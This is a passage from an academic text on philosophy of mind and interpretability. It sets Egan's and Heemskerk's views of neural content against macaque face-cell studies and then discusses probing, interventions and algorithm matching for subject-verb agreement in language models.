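Heemskerk begins with a case that seems to favour Egan. A neuroscientist could say that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain involved in recognising faces, represents a face, a face-like shape, or two dots above a curved line. The activity correlates with all three. On Egan's view, the scientist chooses "face" because it shows readers how the research relates to recognising people.

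Heemskerk's main example is a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, which describes faces much more precisely. They marked the positions of landmarks by hand on pictures of 200 faces and used a statistical method to find the combinations that varied most from face to face. The most important one involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 such dimensions for shape, and another 25 for appearance, which covers things like the texture and colour of the skin. Fifty numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{50}$, then describe any face. Each cell has its own set of fifty numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{50}$, which measure how strongly it responds to each dimension. Its response depends on

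$$a \cdot x = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_{50}x_{50}.$$

With just one dimension of each kind, a face might have a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 2. A cell with the numbers (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and a change in skin colour doesn't affect its output. A cell with the numbers (0, 1) gives 2, and a change in shape doesn't affect its output. Chang and Tsao found that cells in one pair of face regions, ML and MF, responded mainly to shape, and cells in another region, AM, responded mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that all these cells compute the same function, the product $a \cdot x$, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content.

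Egan could reply that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions, just as doubling and tripling are. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that a cell's numbers depend on which aspects of the face it responds to, not on any mathematical principle. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes correlations between cells and their surroundings, so the example so far gives her no reason to add contents.

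Heemskerk's argument from decoding is more promising. An experimenter can often extract information from a cell that the rest of the brain can't. Lee de-Wit and colleagues therefore urged neuroscientists in 2016 to treat the cortex, not the experimenter, as the receiver of a signal. Heemskerk illustrates the difference with a version of Goodman's "grue" that switches from green to blue in 2040. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second at green and 100 times at blue. An experimenter with a clock could use it to detect grue, but the animal can't if the neurons that receive its signal respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. There is a similar limit on inputs, since a system that can't tell the date can't respond to grue. Both limits rule out some contents regardless of what anyone is trying to explain.

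To show that a change of content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells somehow come to carry information about the sounds. The animal would either no longer be able to recognise faces or recognise them by a different method, and in both cases the system would have changed. But this thought experiment also changes the signals that reach the cells. In Egan's story of the two planets, by contrast, Visua and its twin have the same internal signals while the things outside differ, so limiting how their states are decoded could not distinguish the states' contents.

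Heemskerk ends with three principles for finding research in which content belongs to the theory:

1. The researchers propose what the system itself can decode, not just what they can.
2. They describe the content in technical terms, precisely enough to measure it and vary it in experiments.
3. The capacity they are explaining involves dealing with something in the outside world, as recognising a face does.

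By the second principle, Chang and Tsao's talk of cells that represent faces is only a gloss, because they never give "face" a technical definition. "Shape" does satisfy this principle. The first principle is only partly satisfied. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen from the activity of about 200 cells, using a simple linear method. Later brain regions plausibly do something similar, but Heemskerk accepts that this needs further testing.

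The technical definition of shape also leaves a choice between a distal content, the shape of a face, and a proximal one, the arrangement of features in an image. The same numbers describe both, because the landmarks were on pictures and the monkeys saw pictures. Heemskerk takes the content to be distal. Neuroscientists could test this by showing the monkeys real heads from different angles, which would change the image but not the shape of the head.

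### Testing two candidates in a network

Finding out what later brain regions can decode is hard, but in an artificial network researchers can change a state and observe every later effect. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a network's state represents a property of its input. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

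Suppose a language model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are". Its state just before the verb might represent whether the subject is plural or whether the nearest noun is plural. Suppose also that these agree in 90 per cent of ordinary sentences.

To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. Ordinary sentences make a poor test because the subject and the nearest noun usually have the same number. If the state carried only the subject's number, and a probe could read it with 97 per cent accuracy, the same reading would also be right about the nearest noun in about 88 per cent of sentences. The researchers therefore need many sentences like the one about the key, in which the two nouns differ in number. If separate probes for the two properties both do well on those sentences, the state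 carries both pieces of information, and the first condition doesn't settle which one the state represents.

The next step is to change what each probe reads. If $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ is a direction of length 1 along which a probe reads the property, the researchers can replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + (c - w \cdot h)\,w.$$

The reading along $w$ is now $c$, and everything at right angles to $w$ is unchanged. The table gives invented results for "The key to the cabinets".

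| Change to the state | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.08 |
| subject reading set to plural | 0.90 |
| nearest-noun reading set to singular | 0.07 |

The network uses the subject's number to choose the verb and hardly uses the nearest noun's, even though a probe can read both. "The nearest noun is plural" is therefore a bad account of what the state represents in this task. The result is less clear if the probe's directions for the two nouns overlap. With a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the subject reading from −1 to 1 also moves the nearest-noun reading by 0.6, so the researchers would have to check that this second shift didn't cause the change in the verb.

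The second row of the table also bears on misrepresentation. The subject is singular, but the state is the one that normally occurs with a plural subject, and the model makes the mistake we would expect if it represented the subject as plural. Mistakes the model makes without intervention would be better evidence. If it sometimes writes "are" after a singular subject, the subject reading should usually be plural on those occasions.

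The misrepresentation condition may not rule out the disjunctive content "fly or pellet". A scientist could use an electrode to set off the frog's state in an empty tank, and that content would then be false. If errors produced by intervention are enough, the disjunctive content meets the condition. If only errors on ordinary inputs count, someone has to say which ordinary responses are errors, which was the original problem.

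In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks how researchers could find a system's beliefs and goals. He relies on the idea that, roughly, what a state represents depends on what it carries information about and how the system uses it. Both are needed because a probe can find information that the network never uses, such as whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, and an intervention may show that a state matters without showing what normally produces it.

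### Matching a whole algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a test of a whole algorithm instead of a single property. In the example, one possible algorithm stores the subject's number and produces a matching verb, while another stores the nearest noun's number. To compare them, researchers run the network on one sentence, copy the relevant state into a run on a second sentence, and see which verb the network produces. If the state comes from "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" under the subject algorithm and "is" under the nearest-noun algorithm.

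Even if the network follows the subject algorithm perfectly, the nearest-noun algorithm will predict the right verb whenever the nouns in the copied sentence agree in number. It would be right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary sentences, but only half the time if all four combinations of singular and plural were equally common. A high score therefore means little unless the researchers include enough sentences on which the two algorithms make different predictions.

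Testing a whole algorithm imposes a constraint like Shea's on the intermediate steps of a process, because each state has to fill its role alongside the others. But it doesn't fully determine what the stored value is about, because in the algorithm that value is just a variable with two values. The label "subject is plural" also implies something about which new inputs will produce each value. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the best way to study representation is in connection with generalisation and prediction, and new inputs can distinguish between contents that fit all the old inputs. For example, "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair. If the network's state takes the plural value for "The scissors", then "grammatically plural" fits better than "more than one thing".

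### Candidates that stay tied

Information and use can separate many pairs of candidates, but not all of them.

| Candidates | What could separate them |
|---|---|
| the subject is plural / the nearest noun is plural | sentences in which the two nouns differ, followed by interventions |
| the subject is plural / write a plural verb | whether changing the state also affects a later choice between "it" and "they" |
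| there are several keys / the text mentions several keys | nothing inside a model that only reads and writes text |
| edge / shadow, for duplicates on two planets | nothing inside the perceivers |

In the second pair, one content describes the sentence and the other is more like an instruction. The instruction is the better account if changing the state affects only the verb, and the description is better if the change also affects pronouns and answers to questions about how many keys there are. If the state both describes and instructs, Neander's suggestion about the toad would apply, and the state could have both contents without conflict.

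The third pair is harder to decide between. Suppose a text mentions several keys when there was only one. The state is wrong if it represents how many keys there were, and right if it represents what the text mentions. The activations and the model's answers are the same in either case, so no experiment on the model can show which of the two the state represents.

Matthen's defence of cognitive content suggests checking whether the response suits one of the candidate contents. Someone who sees a lighting effect that looks like a ball will cup their hands to pick it up. That suits a ball but not a pattern of light, so we have reason to say that the visual system represents a ball and has made a mistake. A robot that reached for several keys would give us a similar reason. A language model that writes "are" gives us no such reason, because its response suits the text whether or not the text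 is true.

Shea's theory could appeal to how the model was trained. If training rewarded the model only for predicting text, the accuracy of the text made no difference to its success, which favours the content about the text. If engineers then trained it to answer factual questions correctly, the number of real keys would start to affect its success. The content might therefore change even if the state and its effects on the rest of the network stayed the same. Shea can accept this, because task functions depend on history. For Egan, it would be another case in which the content changes while the mechanism stays the same.
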